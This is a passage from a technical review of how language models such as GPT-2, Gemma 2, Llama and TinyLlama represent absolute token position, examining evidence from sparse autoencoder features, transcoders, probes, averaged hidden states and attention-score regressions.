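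Both failures follow from the encoder's arithmetic. Training keeps a token feature's position part, w_n · p_i, from causing errors at the 128 positions in the data, but does not limit it elsewhere. At later positions, a large position part can push the feature over its threshold whatever the token is. For position features, the helix suggests that activations will repeat. It makes two turns per 1,024 positions, so the training data cover only about a quarter of a turn, and training does not teach the encoder to distinguish a position from the one a full turn later. If a feature's value before the ReLU is a sine wave with a period of about 512 positions, a feature that peaks at position 60 will peak again near position 572. The early positions do not follow the helix exactly, so the repeats may not be this regular.

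Other users of Bloom's autoencoders had already noticed the failure. In the comments on the release, one researcher replaced the stream at layer 1 with its reconstruction and measured a next-token loss of 6.45, compared with about 3.3 for the unmodified model. Limiting the evaluation to 128 tokens removed the gap to Bloom's much better figures. A more systematic forum report, also informal, tested the set on 100,000 tokens in contexts of 1,024. The reconstruction error, total activation and number of active features were all reasonable up to position 128 and rose sharply afterwards. The length of the stream vectors changed very little with position, so larger inputs alone do not explain the increase.

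In that report the damage was worst in the early layers, roughly 1 to 4, while the autoencoder closest to the output performed well until about position 200. Position embeddings probably do not explain all of this. Stream vectors after the first layer are about ten times as long as those at the input, so the embedding makes up only a small part of them. One participant in the discussion expected position features to account for some, but not most, of the error in later layers. A reader proposed adding the correct position embedding to the reconstruction to see how much of the damage disappears.

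Reconstruction error normally rises somewhat along the text. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) reports that later tokens are harder to reconstruct, and suggests that their stream vectors contain more features. This could explain a gradual rise, but is unlikely to explain a jump just past the training context length.

Chughtai and Lau also remark that autoencoders trained on the rotary model Pythia do not seem to have this problem. The evidence in the comments on Bloom's release is limited to a plot for one dictionary, trained on the stream after an early layer of a 70-million-parameter Pythia model. The dictionary's performance did not collapse after position 128, but its training data was also different, with texts of varying lengths up to 128 tokens and padding in front of the shorter ones. The researcher who made the plot mentioned both the encoding and the training data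 as possible explanations. Training GPT-2 and Pythia dictionaries on identical contexts would separate the two.

Even if rotary encoding is the reason, the plot does not show that Pythia's stream lacks positional directions. In a head that scores all tokens equally, the coefficient of the BOS signal falls to 0.0078 by position 127 and can only move closer to zero after that. Training a dictionary on 128-token contexts therefore covers almost the full range of such a signal, so longer contexts would cause few problems. GPT-2's position embeddings, by contrast, continue around the helix into regions outside the dictionary's training data.

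### Position in deeper layers

Token and position features are cleanly separated before any attention layer has acted. Chughtai and Lau do not expect this to last, since attention mixes the two kinds of information. Dictionaries change abruptly after the first layer. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (2026) compared feature directions between layers of GPT-2 small and found that 86.8% of the features at layer 0 have no match at layer 1, even when a cosine similarity of 0.3 counts as a match. From layer 1 to layer 2, the figure is only 16.0%. Position embeddings are probably not the main cause, because the figure for the first step in Gemma-2-2B, a rotary model, is almost as high, at 82.8%. Still, one cannot assume that the fifty features from the input survive in later layers.

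Some of the best evidence about position beyond the input comes from individual neurons rather than dictionaries. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for universal neurons, which are MLP neurons that activate on the same inputs in five GPT-2 models trained from different random starting points. Some of these are position neurons, whose activation follows absolute position and depends little on the token or its context. Gurnee and colleagues identified them by computing the mutual information between activation and position, which measures how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The position neurons show a variety of activation patterns over the context and are concentrated in layers 0 to 2.

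Gurnee and colleagues find the presence of these neurons somewhat surprising, since the position embeddings could have supplied the same outputs directly. Whatever their purpose, the neurons are part of GPT-2 itself, so they cannot be artefacts of training a dictionary. They apply a nonlinear function to position and write the result back into the residual stream, so a dictionary in layer 1, 2 or 3 could learn position features that have no equivalent at the input.

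Traces of position also appear much deeper in the network. They turned up when Dorrell applied Bloom's layer-8 autoencoder to about 65,000 tokens, in contexts of 128, to test predictions about how features can overlap. One feature is active on 6% to 38% of tokens in the first 40 positions of a context and on almost none later. Another is active on 9% to 22% of late tokens. Neither meets the strict definition of a position feature, because something other than position determines which early or late tokens activate it. They look more like the mixtures that are nearly absent at the input.

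Dorrell then fed stream vectors from other layers to the same autoencoder. With vectors from layer 6, the early feature was active on every token in the first 40 positions. With vectors from layer 4, the late feature was active on at least 99% of tokens after position 40. The autoencoder fits these layers poorly, leaving 47% of the variance unexplained at layer 6 and 77% at layer 4, compared with 14% at layer 8. But a poor fit alone would not separate early tokens from late ones so neatly. The stream in layers 4 and 6 must contain position information along these features' encoder directions, probably in a stronger form than at layer 8.

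A forum comment about another GPT-2 small autoencoder describes position features of a different shape. The commenter trained the autoencoder with extra penalties, including one on features that are active too often, and examined the nine dense features that remained, those active on more than 10% of tokens. Three of these, active on 63%, 37% and 34% of tokens, vary in strength with position in the 128-token context. Their activations at any one position are scattered, which the commenter took as a sign that they also contain other information. The commenter was unsure whether GPT-2 really uses such features.

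Another of the nine features is most active on the second token after a full stop or a line break and weakens over the next few tokens. An autoencoder trained on the first layer's input could not learn this feature, because those vectors do not depend on preceding tokens, so this dictionary must have been trained on activations from later in the network. The feature tracks position within a sentence, which a model can compute from punctuation with or without position embeddings. Finding a similar feature in a rotary model would therefore not show that the model represents absolute position.

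The most ambitious attempt to connect these observations is a forum post from February 2025, which its author presents as speculation. It plots average feature activation against position for sparse autoencoders on all 12 layers of GPT-2 small. In most layers the average rises and falls twice over 1,024 positions, as expected if it followed a helix with two turns. In layers 1 to 3 it rises and falls four times. The pattern disappeared when the author set the position embeddings to zero or shuffled them. Bloom's autoencoders also show two distinct groups of features in layers 0 to 3, one with high activations and one with low. The author hypothesizes that position features are active mainly in the early layers, and that they lead to two groups of features in different subspaces, which makes the frequency appear to double.

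Removing or shuffling the embeddings shows that they cause the oscillation, but not which features are responsible, because an average over a whole dictionary could oscillate even if no single feature depended mainly on position. The doubling may also have a simpler explanation, in which it comes from how the dictionary encodes position and not from GPT-2 itself. Suppose a dictionary represents one sine-shaped coordinate s with two features that point in opposite directions. Their activations, max(0, s) and max(0, −s), add up to |s|, which has twice as many crests as s. Dorrell proves that an idealised dictionary needs such a pair for a single coordinate that is active more than half the time. Plotting each feature of layers 1 to 3 against position would show whether such pairs exist.

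## Dictionaries trained on rotary models

The main evidence against the strong claim comes from Gemma 2 2B, a rotary model that Google released in 2024. Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied the autoencoders trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with about 16,000 features per layer. They wanted to explain dense features, which are active on more than 10% of tokens and which many researchers suspected were a by-product of training. They found that some of these features follow position.

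### Three classes of position feature in Gemma 2

For each dense feature, Sun and colleagues took the decoder direction d_n and computed the projection d_n · x_i for every token in 5,000 contexts of 1,024 tokens. They then used Spearman's rank correlation ρ to compare the projection with the token's distance from the start of the context, from the last newline and from the last full stop. Spearman's ρ correlates the ranks of the values instead of the values themselves, so it equals 1 or −1 for any relationship that always rises or always falls, even a curved one. They counted a feature as tracking position in the context, the paragraph or the sentence if |ρ| was above 0.4 for the corresponding distance.

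Sentence and paragraph features are prominent before layer 10, while context-position features occur throughout the model. In plots of ρ, each class forms a group of outliers among the dense features. In layer 5, for example, feature 4341 marks the beginnings of sentences, feature 8680 marks the beginnings of paragraphs, and feature 697 follows position in the context. Sun and colleagues compare the context-position features to the position neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found in GPT-2, and believe the other two classes are new. They suggest that such features are dense because position always matters for prediction. Predicting a full stop, for instance, requires information about how far into the sentence the model is.

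Only the context-position class is relevant to absolute position, since punctuation is enough to explain the other two, as it is for the sentence feature in GPT-2. The paragraph features do seem to involve more than detecting newlines. When Sun and colleagues inserted extra newlines only for formatting, feature 8680 kept following the real paragraph breaks. That result concerns text structure and doesn't show whether the residual stream contains a token's index.

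The classes also overlap. Paragraphs usually end with a full stop, so features that correlate with distance from the last full stop tend to correlate with distance from the last newline. In texts with few newlines, the distance from the last newline grows with the distance from the start, so paragraph features could also be hard to tell apart from context-position features. When a feature passes more than one test, the overview of layers by Sun and colleagues lists it under context position first.

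### What the correlation establishes

A threshold of 0.4 is low, because at that value position accounts for only about 16% of the variance in the ranks. Always guessing the middle of a 1,024-token context would give a typical error of 296 tokens. A linear estimate from a direction with ρ = 0.4 would reduce this only to 271, and even one with ρ = 0.9 would leave an error of 129. A feature near the threshold therefore depends mainly on something other than position and would not meet the definition of a position feature used here, though one far above it might.

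Nor does a high ρ require the projection to change along the whole context. Suppose that a direction has its highest projections inside one band of positions and shows no trend outside it. The rank correlation with position then comes to

ρ = 3w(2c − 1)

where w is the width of the band and c its centre, both as fractions of the context. A band that covers the first 16% of the context gives ρ = −0.40. So a direction that separates the first 160 or so tokens from the rest, and carries no information about whether a later token stands at position 300 or 900, can reach the threshold. The BOS signal that the softmax creates would behave in much this way if the values of other tokens drowned it out later in the text.

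Another limitation is that Sun and colleagues used projections rather than feature activations. They expected the direction to carry the information whether or not the projection was large enough to activate the feature. If a feature is active on 20% of tokens, 80% of the points in its correlation come from tokens on which it is inactive. The encoder vector, which determines the activation, may also point in a somewhat different direction from d_n. This matters little for the strong claim, which is about the stream, because the projection measures the stream directly. It matters more to anyone who reads features off a dictionary, since the activations of feature 697 could follow position less closely than the projections do.

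Position also correlates with other properties of ordinary text. Later tokens have more text before them, so a direction that reflects how well the model has identified the topic would show a trend along the context. If the contexts start where documents start, titles and introductions are also overrepresented among early tokens. Placing the same passage at different positions, after different lengths of unrelated text, would help separate position from these other properties. Averaging over the whole vocabulary, as Chughtai and Lau did for GPT-2's first layer, is impossible deeper in a network, where the vectors depend on the preceding text.

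It is unknown whether Gemma 2 uses its context-position directions. Sun and colleagues steered text generation with dense features that seem to follow the current topic, and ablated others that affect how uncertain the model's predictions are, but they report no intervention on the position class. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* tests whether image models with learned position embeddings use their position features, by swapping only those features' activations between patches of the same image. Classification accuracy fell by 24 to 31 percentage points more than when the activations came from the same patch of another image. One could run the same test on Gemma 2 by swapping activations between early and late tokens.

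A trained rotary model has directions in its residual stream, at depths throughout the network, whose coefficients tend to rise or fall with a token's absolute position across thousands of texts. This is good evidence against the strong claim, but it doesn't show how precisely these directions encode position, or whether they do so only as a by-product of encoding something else.

### Do dense features come from the model or from training?

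If dense features were artefacts of how autoencoders learn, other dictionaries might not contain them. Sun and colleagues tested whether they are artefacts using layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B. They trained an autoencoder, removed the subspace spanned by its dense features from the activations, and trained a second autoencoder on what was left. As a control, they trained a third after removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features. The second autoencoder learned far fewer dense features than the first or the third, both with 16,384 features and with 32,768. If training produced dense features regardless of the data, the second autoencoder should have learned new ones in the remaining directions. The number of dense features also levelled off within about the first 100,000 training steps and did not fall with longer training.

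This supports the view that dense features reflect the model, but the experiment tested the dense features of one layer as a group. In the Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 25, about 40% of the dense features lie largely in directions that have little direct effect on the choice of next token, and about another 20% promote or suppress tokens that begin with a particular letter, so position features were probably a small part of what the experiment removed. A more specific test would remove only the context-position directions at an early layer and check whether a retrained dictionary still learned features that follow position.

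Individual dense features are less stable than the subspace they span. According to an earlier workshop paper from 2025, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, training with a different random seed gives nearly the same dense subspace but different features within it. A small calculation shows why. Let a be a coordinate that follows position and b one that follows something else, along perpendicular directions d_1 and d_2. Then

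a d_1 + b d_2 = ((a + b)/√2) · (d_1 + d_2)/√2 + ((a − b)/√2) · (d_1 − d_2)/√2

so two mixed features reconstruct the stream exactly as well as two pure ones. For sparse coordinates the penalty favours the pure version, because usually only one of the two is active. If both are active on nearly every token, this advantage disappears. With a and b independent and equally variable, each mixed feature has an ordinary correlation of only 0.71 with a. A moderate ρ is therefore compatible with a cleaner position direction somewhere in the dense subspace, and feature 697 need not have an exact counterpart in another dictionary.

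In both GPT-2 and Gemma 2, most of the densest features also come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Such a pair can represent the two signs of a single coordinate, like the sine-shaped one suggested for GPT-2. If the coordinate rises along the text, one feature would be active early and the other late. The test by Sun and colleagues uses the absolute value of ρ, so it would count such a pair as two position features even though they represent a single direction.

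### Penalties that remove dense features

Newer dictionaries may contain no such features even if the model's stream has the same directions, because some researchers now train dictionaries to avoid dense features. A common sparsity penalty adds a fixed amount λ for each active feature. If feature n is active on a share p_n of tokens, the average penalty is λ Σ_n p_n. This depends only on the total, so one feature active on half of all tokens adds as much as fifty features active on 1% each.

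Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in a collection of research notes from Google DeepMind, added a term that grows with the square of the frequency. Up to constant factors, their penalty is

λ Σ_n p_n (1 + p_n / p_0)

where p_0 sets the frequency at which the extra term becomes important. Take p_0 = 0.1 and a context-position feature active on half of all tokens. Its cost rises from 0.5λ to 3λ. If ten features, each active on 5% of tokens, could replace it, together they would cost only 0.75λ. In dictionaries of 131,000 features for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the new penalty largely eliminated dense features, and reconstruction became only slightly worse.

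Smith and colleagues are unsure whether this is an improvement. Dense features may represent something meaningful, and the penalty may only split them into rarer features that are no easier to interpret. Position features would probably not split cleanly, because features that all depend on one rising coordinate cannot divide the context into neat successive bands. To be active on few tokens, most of them would have to combine position with something else, such as responding to nouns late in the context. Their correlation with position could easily be below 0.4.

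The dictionary might also leave position in its reconstruction error. This happens even without a frequency penalty. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* set the position features of four image models to zero and added back what the dictionary had failed to reconstruct. A linear classifier could still identify a patch's exact position in 57% to 93% of cases, against 0.5% by chance.

Google DeepMind applied a frequency penalty in its next release, for the Gemma 3 models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) report that an aggressive version of the penalty eliminated every feature active on more than 10% of tokens from the residual-stream autoencoders, measured on 50,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. They do not examine position features. Sun and colleagues' procedure starts by selecting dense features, so it would find nothing in these dictionaries, regardless of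 what Gemma 3's residual stream contains. A search for position features in these models would have to include the rarer features and the reconstruction error.

### Transcoders

For transcoders the evidence is much thinner. A limited search turned up no report of position features in transcoders trained on Gemma, Llama or Qwen. This may only mean that nobody has looked, and there are reasons why such features could be hard to find. A transcoder needs them only if position affects the MLP's output, and some designs can handle part of that effect without any features. Many of the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders add a linear shortcut from input to output:

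ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b + W_skip x

If the MLP acts roughly linearly on a position direction u, the term W_skip u can reproduce the result, so the sparse features don't need to.

The closest available inspection is of Claude 3.5 Haiku. In preliminary work reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), Chen and Batson examined the ten densest features of a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. They found plausible interpretations for six, mostly related to tokenization and grammar. One is active on content words, another on newlines, another on commas, and two concern where a sentence is likely or unlikely to end. They also compared the ten features with the dense autoencoder features in the workshop paper, which include some for context position, and saw a clear resemblance in only one case, a feature for the meaning of phrases. None of the features they could interpret seems to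 track position in the context.

Ten features out of 30 million are a small sample, and four of the ten remain unexplained. The same model has sparser features that count the characters in a line, so the densest features are a poor guide to the rest of the dictionary. The post also does not state which position encoding Claude 3.5 Haiku uses, so its results are not evidence for or against the claim about rotary models.

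Chen and Batson found no pairs of opposite features either. The two features closest to complementary in meaning are one for places where a sentence may end and one for places where it probably will not, and their decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of only −0.14. They argue that autoencoder features represent the contents of the stream, whereas transcoder features represent changes that the MLP makes, and that opposite contents need not lead to opposite changes. A transcoder might therefore have a feature for early tokens without an opposite feature for late ones.

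### Comparing matched models

The cleanest test would be to train two language models that differ only in their position encoding, then train the same kind of dictionary on both. EleutherAI trained such pairs in 2021 to compare their losses, but none of the work discussed here trains dictionaries on such a pair.

Work on image models comes closer to a controlled comparison. In *How Vision Transformers Represent Position*, autoencoders for four models with learned position embeddings each contain 18 to 24 position features out of 3,840. Most of these features are active in one or two neighbouring rows or columns of the 14-by-14 grid of patches. The same kind of search found nothing comparable in the two rotary models for which the paper reports results. Two models in the study share a training recipe and reach the same accuracy, but the paper uses them to compare how spatial structure develops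 through the layers, and none of the four learned-embedding dictionaries comes from either model.

The search also favours features confined to a few rows or columns. Row selectivity is the mean activation in a feature's most active row divided by the mean over the whole grid, and column selectivity is calculated the same way. A feature equally active in two rows and silent elsewhere scores 7. On average, the position features of the learned-embedding models score between 5.2 and 9.8, while the most selective features in the rotary models reach at most 3.4. But a feature whose activation rises evenly from zero in the top row to its maximum in the bottom row would score only 2, even if it depended only on position. The low scores in the rotary models are therefore evidence against narrow bands, but they do not rule out gradual trends like those in Gemma 2.

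The dictionaries represent rotary models less faithfully than learned-embedding models, which weakens even the evidence against bands. One of the paper's measures is the rank correlation between how similar two patches' vectors are and how close the patches lie in the image. Replacing one rotary model's activations with their reconstructions raised this correlation by up to 0.214, compared with shifts of about 0.065 in two learned-embedding models. Yet before the fifth of twelve blocks, linear classifiers could read a patch's row or column from all four rotary models in the study, with 95% to 100% accuracy at the border of the image and 14% to 56% in the interior, where chance is about 7%. A dictionary can therefore lack recognisable position features even when a linear classifier can read position from its model's stream.

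### Narrow bumps and broad gradients

The narrow bumps in GPT-2's first layer look quite different from the broad trends that Sun and colleagues found in Gemma 2.

| | GPT-2 small | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Where the features are | Input to the first layer | Layers throughout the model |
| Shape | Bump over a range of neighbouring positions | Gradual rise or fall along the context |
| Influence of the token | Almost none | Not measured separately |
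| Context length in the analysis | 128 tokens for most of it | 1,024 tokens |
| How the researchers selected them | High average activation at some position, over the whole vocabulary | Active on more than 10% of tokens, and \|ρ\| above 0.4 |

These shapes fit what each architecture can easily produce. GPT-2's helix has coordinates that peak in the middle of a text, while the softmax in a rotary model most readily produces a coordinate that falls steadily.

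But the selection methods account for part of the contrast. By the formula above, a direction that stands out over only 16 of 1,024 positions has a |ρ| below 0.05, wherever those positions are. A feature limited to them would be active on 1.6% of tokens and would not count as dense, so Sun and colleagues would have missed narrow bumps if Gemma 2 had any. In a 128-token context, a feature of the same width would be active on 12.5% of tokens. Whether a position feature is dense therefore depends partly on the context length.

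Depth is another difference. GPT-2's neat bumps come from the input to the first layer, and the broader, mixed features in its deeper dictionaries may be more like Gemma 2's. Sun and colleagues also found opposite pairs in an autoencoder trained on layer 11 of GPT-2, but they looked for position features only in Gemma 2. To show how much of the contrast comes from the encoding, one could run their test on GPT-2's deeper layers and plot the average activation of every feature in Gemma 2's early layers against position.

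## Position in the hidden states of rotary models, measured without a dictionary

A dictionary's features can miss position information that is in the residual stream, because the dictionary can leave it in the reconstruction error. Two simpler methods use the stream vectors directly. One trains a probe, a small classifier, to predict a token's position from its vector. The other averages the vectors at one position over thousands of texts, which mostly cancels the effects of particular wordings and leaves the effect of position.

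### Probes and averages

Early evidence came from models with no position encoding. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained 1.3-billion-parameter language models on texts of 1,024 tokens. For each layer, they trained a two-layer probe to predict which of the 1,024 positions a token held. In the model without position encoding, the probe started at chance, became clearly better within four layers, and by the middle layer was about as accurate as the probe for a model with learned embeddings. It was most accurate near the start of a text and became less precise further in. All the models lost much of their position information in the final layers.

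Haviv and colleagues conjectured that the causal mask lets a token estimate how many tokens precede it. Their results for models without the mask support this. Models that fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions had a perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) of 147 without a position encoding and about 4 with one. Word order matters to the causal model too. When they shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one, the average loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11. But the model could be using only the distance back to each word, so this result doesn't show that it uses absolute position.

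None of these models was rotary. The closest was a model with ALiBi, which lowers each attention score in proportion to the offset between the two tokens. Its residual stream contained less position information than that of the model with no position encoding. A model that gets offsets directly may benefit less from computing absolute positions, and the same could hold for rotary models.

Kazemnejad et al. and Chi et al. later worked out how the causal mask could supply position information. But the variance result showed that a nonlinear probe can detect signals that have no corresponding direction for a dictionary to learn.

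Linear probes are therefore more informative here. *Through the Bottleneck* (S, Sojitra and Chauhan, 2026) trained one on the stream at layer 12 of a rotary model with 114 million parameters. The probe sorted tokens into 16 position bins with 37% accuracy, where chance is 6.25%. This is only weak evidence that the stream encodes position, because the texts were simple children's stories. Such stories tend to open alike, so a probe that recognised typical opening phrases would also do well.

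Averages make it possible to compare models. Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, split the stream vector at position t of text c into four parts:

h_{c,t} = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_{c,t}

Here μ is the average over all texts and positions, pos_t is the average at position t minus μ, and ctx_c is the average over text c minus μ. The last term is the remainder. They applied this to 6,400 texts per model. To measure the size of the positional part, they divided its largest singular value by the largest singular value of all the vectors after subtracting μ. This roughly compares the spread along the strongest positional direction with the spread along the strongest direction overall.

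For GPT-2, the ratio averaged over layers is 0.84 on one collection of web text and 0.76 on Wikipedia text. For Llama 2, a rotary model with 7 billion parameters, it is 0.14 and 0.07 on the same collections and 0.21 on computer code. Averaging over 6,400 texts does not completely remove the effect of their wording, but the remaining noise should produce a ratio of only about 1/√6,400, or 0.0125. Llama 2 therefore has a positional component, though it is much smaller than GPT-2's. Squaring these ratios gives the variance of the strongest positional direction relative to that of the strongest direction overall, which is between 0.5% and 4% in Llama 2 and between 58% and 71% in GPT-2.

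The two models differ less in how many dimensions the positional averages occupy, which Song and Zhong estimate at about 11 or 12 for GPT-2 and about 9 for Llama 2. They excluded the first token of each text, so the Llama 2 figures are not just the result of an unusual vector at position 0. But their averages include everything that changes along a typical text, such as the topic gradually becoming clearer, as well as position.

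### Positional vectors in TinyLlama

Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors*, compared encodings more directly. They started from TinyLlama, a rotary model with 1.1 billion parameters, and trained variants with rotary encoding, ALiBi or no position encoding on another 50 billion tokens each, with a context of 2,048 tokens. Because these variants all started from a rotary model, the researchers also trained a model without position encoding from scratch as a check.

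Their positional vector p_t is the average hidden state at position t and a given layer, taken over about 32,000 texts. Subtracting the average over all positions gives what they call the positional basis:

v_t = u + m_t + c_t, with p_t = u + m_t

The formula applies to any vector in the model, such as a stream vector or the value vector of an attention head. The mean u is the same at every position, the basis m_t depends on position alone, and c_t depends on the text.

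After the first layer, only about the first four tokens have clearly distinct positional vectors, and the rest lie close together. By the seventh layer, the vectors for all positions are spread out. These results come from plots of the main directions of variation, where a few extreme points can make small differences among the others hard to see, so later positions may still differ slightly after the first layer.

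Dong and colleagues also show how this could begin without a BOS token. If a head gave every visible token equal weight, its average output would be the same at every position, because it would always be averaging typical tokens. But real heads give some tokens more weight than others. Suppose a token's score equals some property e of the token, and the head also copies e as the value. The first token can attend only to itself, so its output is its own e. Later tokens can attend to several tokens, and the softmax gives more weight to those with a high e. If e is normally distributed over tokens with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output is 0 at the first token, about 0.37 at the second and about 0.97 at the hundredth, and it approaches 1 after that.

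The component along a fixed direction therefore changes with position, steeply at first and then hardly at all. Dong and colleagues show that this also holds with rotary encoding if the head uses a pair of dimensions that rotates slowly enough.

To find out where later tokens get their positional vectors, Dong and colleagues removed different parts of the attention values of early tokens and measured the perplexity. These are the results for the rotary variant:

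| Part removed from the values | Tokens 1 to 4 | Tokens 4 to 256 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.06 | 6.06 |
| Positional basis m_t | Above 1,000 | 6.11 |
| Positional vector u + m_t | 12.28 | 6.24 |
| The whole value | 11.98 | 6.44 |
| Text-dependent part c_t | 6.63 | 6.85 |

Dong and colleagues found that removing the positional basis from the first four tokens severely degrades the model's performance. The cosine similarity between the original and new positional vectors of later tokens falls to 0.17. Removing the basis from about 250 other tokens has almost no effect on performance, and the similarity stays at 0.99. The researchers conclude that the first tokens serve as anchors from which the positional vectors of all later tokens develop.

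In the table, removing the positional basis does far more damage than removing the whole value, even though the basis is only one part of the value. Attention sinks probably explain this. These are tokens, usually at the very start, that receive a large share of attention from all positions, whatever the text. A head can attend to a sink without much effect if the value there is close to zero. In that case m_t is approximately −u, and subtracting m_t turns a value near zero into u. A head that gives the sink 60% of its attention then adds 0.6u to its output at every later position. The model would fail because of this added vector, not because it had lost information about position.

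Results for larger rotary models fit this explanation. In Yi-9B, deleting the first tokens' values raises perplexity only from 7.08 to 8.03, but removing their positional basis raises it above 1,000. The same two changes raise perplexity from 6.74 to 16.27 and above 1,000 in Llama-3-8B, and from 7.97 to 9.51 and 217 in Qwen1.5-7B. Deleting whole values is the fairer test of what the first tokens contribute. By that test, rotary models depend on them moderately, whereas the TinyLlama variant without position encoding depends on them entirely, since deleting four values raises its perplexity from 7.56 to above 1,000.

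Two other experiments by Dong and colleagues give better evidence that position spreads from the start of the text. They trained variants in which each token could attend only to the last 512 tokens. With each layer, about 512 more positions acquired positional vectors distinct from those of later positions. Information can travel only one window per layer in such a model, so this is the expected result if position spreads from the start.

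The second experiment slowed the rotation. Reducing the rotation angles makes large offsets look like smaller ones, and is a standard way to let a rotary model read texts longer than its context. When Dong and colleagues did this for texts two and four times the normal length, the rotary variant's positional vectors stretched by factors of 2.05 and 3.75. If the vectors depended only on how many tokens the mask leaves visible, slowing the rotation should not stretch them so regularly. The offset to the first tokens probably contributes as well, as the architecture allows. The variant without position encoding stretched by a factor of 2.56 when Dong and colleagues multiplied its attention scores by 1.2, so factors other than rotation can also set the scale.

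### Position beyond the first tokens

In *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) looked for a position signal beyond the early tokens in rotary models including Llama 2, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen1.5. They averaged hidden states over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000, smoothed the averages over windows of 100 positions and discarded the first 30 tokens. Then they fitted a cubic curve to each channel, meaning each of the several thousand numbers in the stream vector. They counted a channel as positional if its curve rose throughout the text or fell throughout it in more than a quarter of the layers. They usually found dozens or hundreds of such channels per model.

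Random strings have no introductions or developing topics, so this result avoids the main weakness of averages over ordinary text. It also shows that the signal continues past the first few dozen tokens. However, the number of positional channels is a poor measure of the number of positional directions, because a single direction normally has non-zero entries in most channels and could produce hundreds of positional channels. Song and Zhong's estimate of about nine dimensions for Llama 2 is a better guide.

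Yu and colleagues then tested what determines the values in these channels. The values at tokens 400 to 600 changed a lot when they prevented those tokens from attending to the first 400, but hardly changed when they instead lowered the position numbers used in the rotation by 200. They conclude that the mask is the main source. This seems to conflict with the regular stretching in TinyLlama, but the interventions differ. A shift of 200 turns a slow rotary pair by only a small angle and applies to 200 tokens, whereas slowing the rotation changes every token in every layer, and the effects can build up with depth.

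Yu and colleagues also give some of the best evidence that a rotary model uses the position signal. They had Mistral 7B look up one of 50 key-value pairs, a task in which it tends to neglect pairs in the middle of the list. In layers 15 to 20, they subtracted 0.3 from positional channel 213 at the tokens of one pair. Attention to that pair rose above the level of the first pair, whether or not the altered pair was the one to look up. The experiment needs a control, since an equal change to a channel unrelated to position might also increase attention. Still, it goes further than the work on context-position features in Gemma Scope, because it intervenes on the position signal.

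### Measuring position in attention scores

Ruscio and colleagues approached the matter from attention. They studied Llama, Qwen and Mistral models on 64 passages from Wikipedia, each 256 tokens long. For every head they fitted two models to a sample of 4,000 attention scores. The base model gives each relative offset its own free parameter, so that it can reproduce any function of the offset:

s_ij = f(i − j) + error

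The full model adds linear terms in i and j. Leakage is the gain in the share of variance explained, ΔR² = R²_full − R²_base. If scores depend on position only through the offset, as they do under rotary encoding when queries and keys are fixed, the gain should be close to zero.

Absolute position adds an average of 0.014 to the fraction of variance explained in a head for Llama-3.2-3B, 0.015 for Qwen-2.5-3B and 0.018 for Mistral-7B, though the gain is 0.24 in Mistral's most affected head. On Llama-3.2-1B, strings of random tokens produce about the same leakage as natural text, so the topic of a passage cannot be the cause.

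Leakage is highest at the start. In Llama-3.2-3B it is 0.296 for tokens at positions 0 to 4, 0.080 at positions 5 to 11 and 0.032 at positions 12 to 24. After position 24 it never exceeds 0.016. The other two models have almost the same profile.

Attention sinks could produce much of this profile. Scores for the first token are often unusual at any offset, and the linear terms can partly capture that. The first token is in five of the 15 possible pairs at query positions 0 to 4, but in fewer than 1% of the pairs at query positions 100 to 199. Its unusual scores would therefore look like position dependence that is strong early in the text and weak later.

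Other experiments in the same paper show that the sink follows the token rather than the position. Moving BOS to position 8 moved the strongest attention there in Llama and Mistral, and putting a random uncommon word at position 0 suppressed the sink. One could separate the two possibilities by repeating the regression without any pair that involves the first token.

### What the ablations separate

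Ruscio and colleagues attribute leakage to both the growing softmax denominator under the causal mask and position information in the residual stream. To separate the two, they removed the causal mask from every layer, without retraining, and measured leakage again. They attributed the leakage that remained to the residual stream and the rest to the mask. On average, 35% of the leakage remained in Llama-3.2-3B, 9% in Qwen and 12% in Mistral.

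This split doesn't fit the definition of leakage, which is based on scores before the softmax, and those scores don't include the denominator. A rotary score depends only on the two stream vectors and the offset between their positions, so any further dependence on position must come through the stream vectors.

Removing the mask also changes what every layer writes into the stream, as Ruscio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Kim and colleagues derived how the mask affects the second layer's scores through the first layer's output. On this reading, the ablation shows that most of the position information in the stream depends on the mask, but not that most of the leakage bypasses the stream.

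The first layer raises another problem. Its scores are computed from token embeddings, queries, keys and the rotation before the mask is applied. Removing the mask therefore cannot change them, and 100% of any first-layer leakage should remain. Ruscio and colleagues report about 50% for Mistral's first layer, between 50% and 70% for every layer of Llama-3.2-3B, and between 15% and 30% for every layer of Qwen. Perhaps they computed the measure on attention weights after the softmax, in which case the denominator would matter after all, but then their formula does not describe what they measured.

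The reported shares also conflict with each other:

| Model | Share remaining, all heads together | Average of the layers' shares | Lowest and highest layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 62% | About 50% and 70% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 9% | 21% | About 15% and 30% |
| Mistral-7B | 12% | 66% | About 50% and 90% |

The first two columns cannot describe the same measurement. The overall share is an average of the layers' shares, weighted toward layers with more leakage. Some difference between the columns is therefore normal, but the overall share has to lie between the lowest and highest layer shares, and in all three models it lies below the lowest. It is unclear which column to trust.

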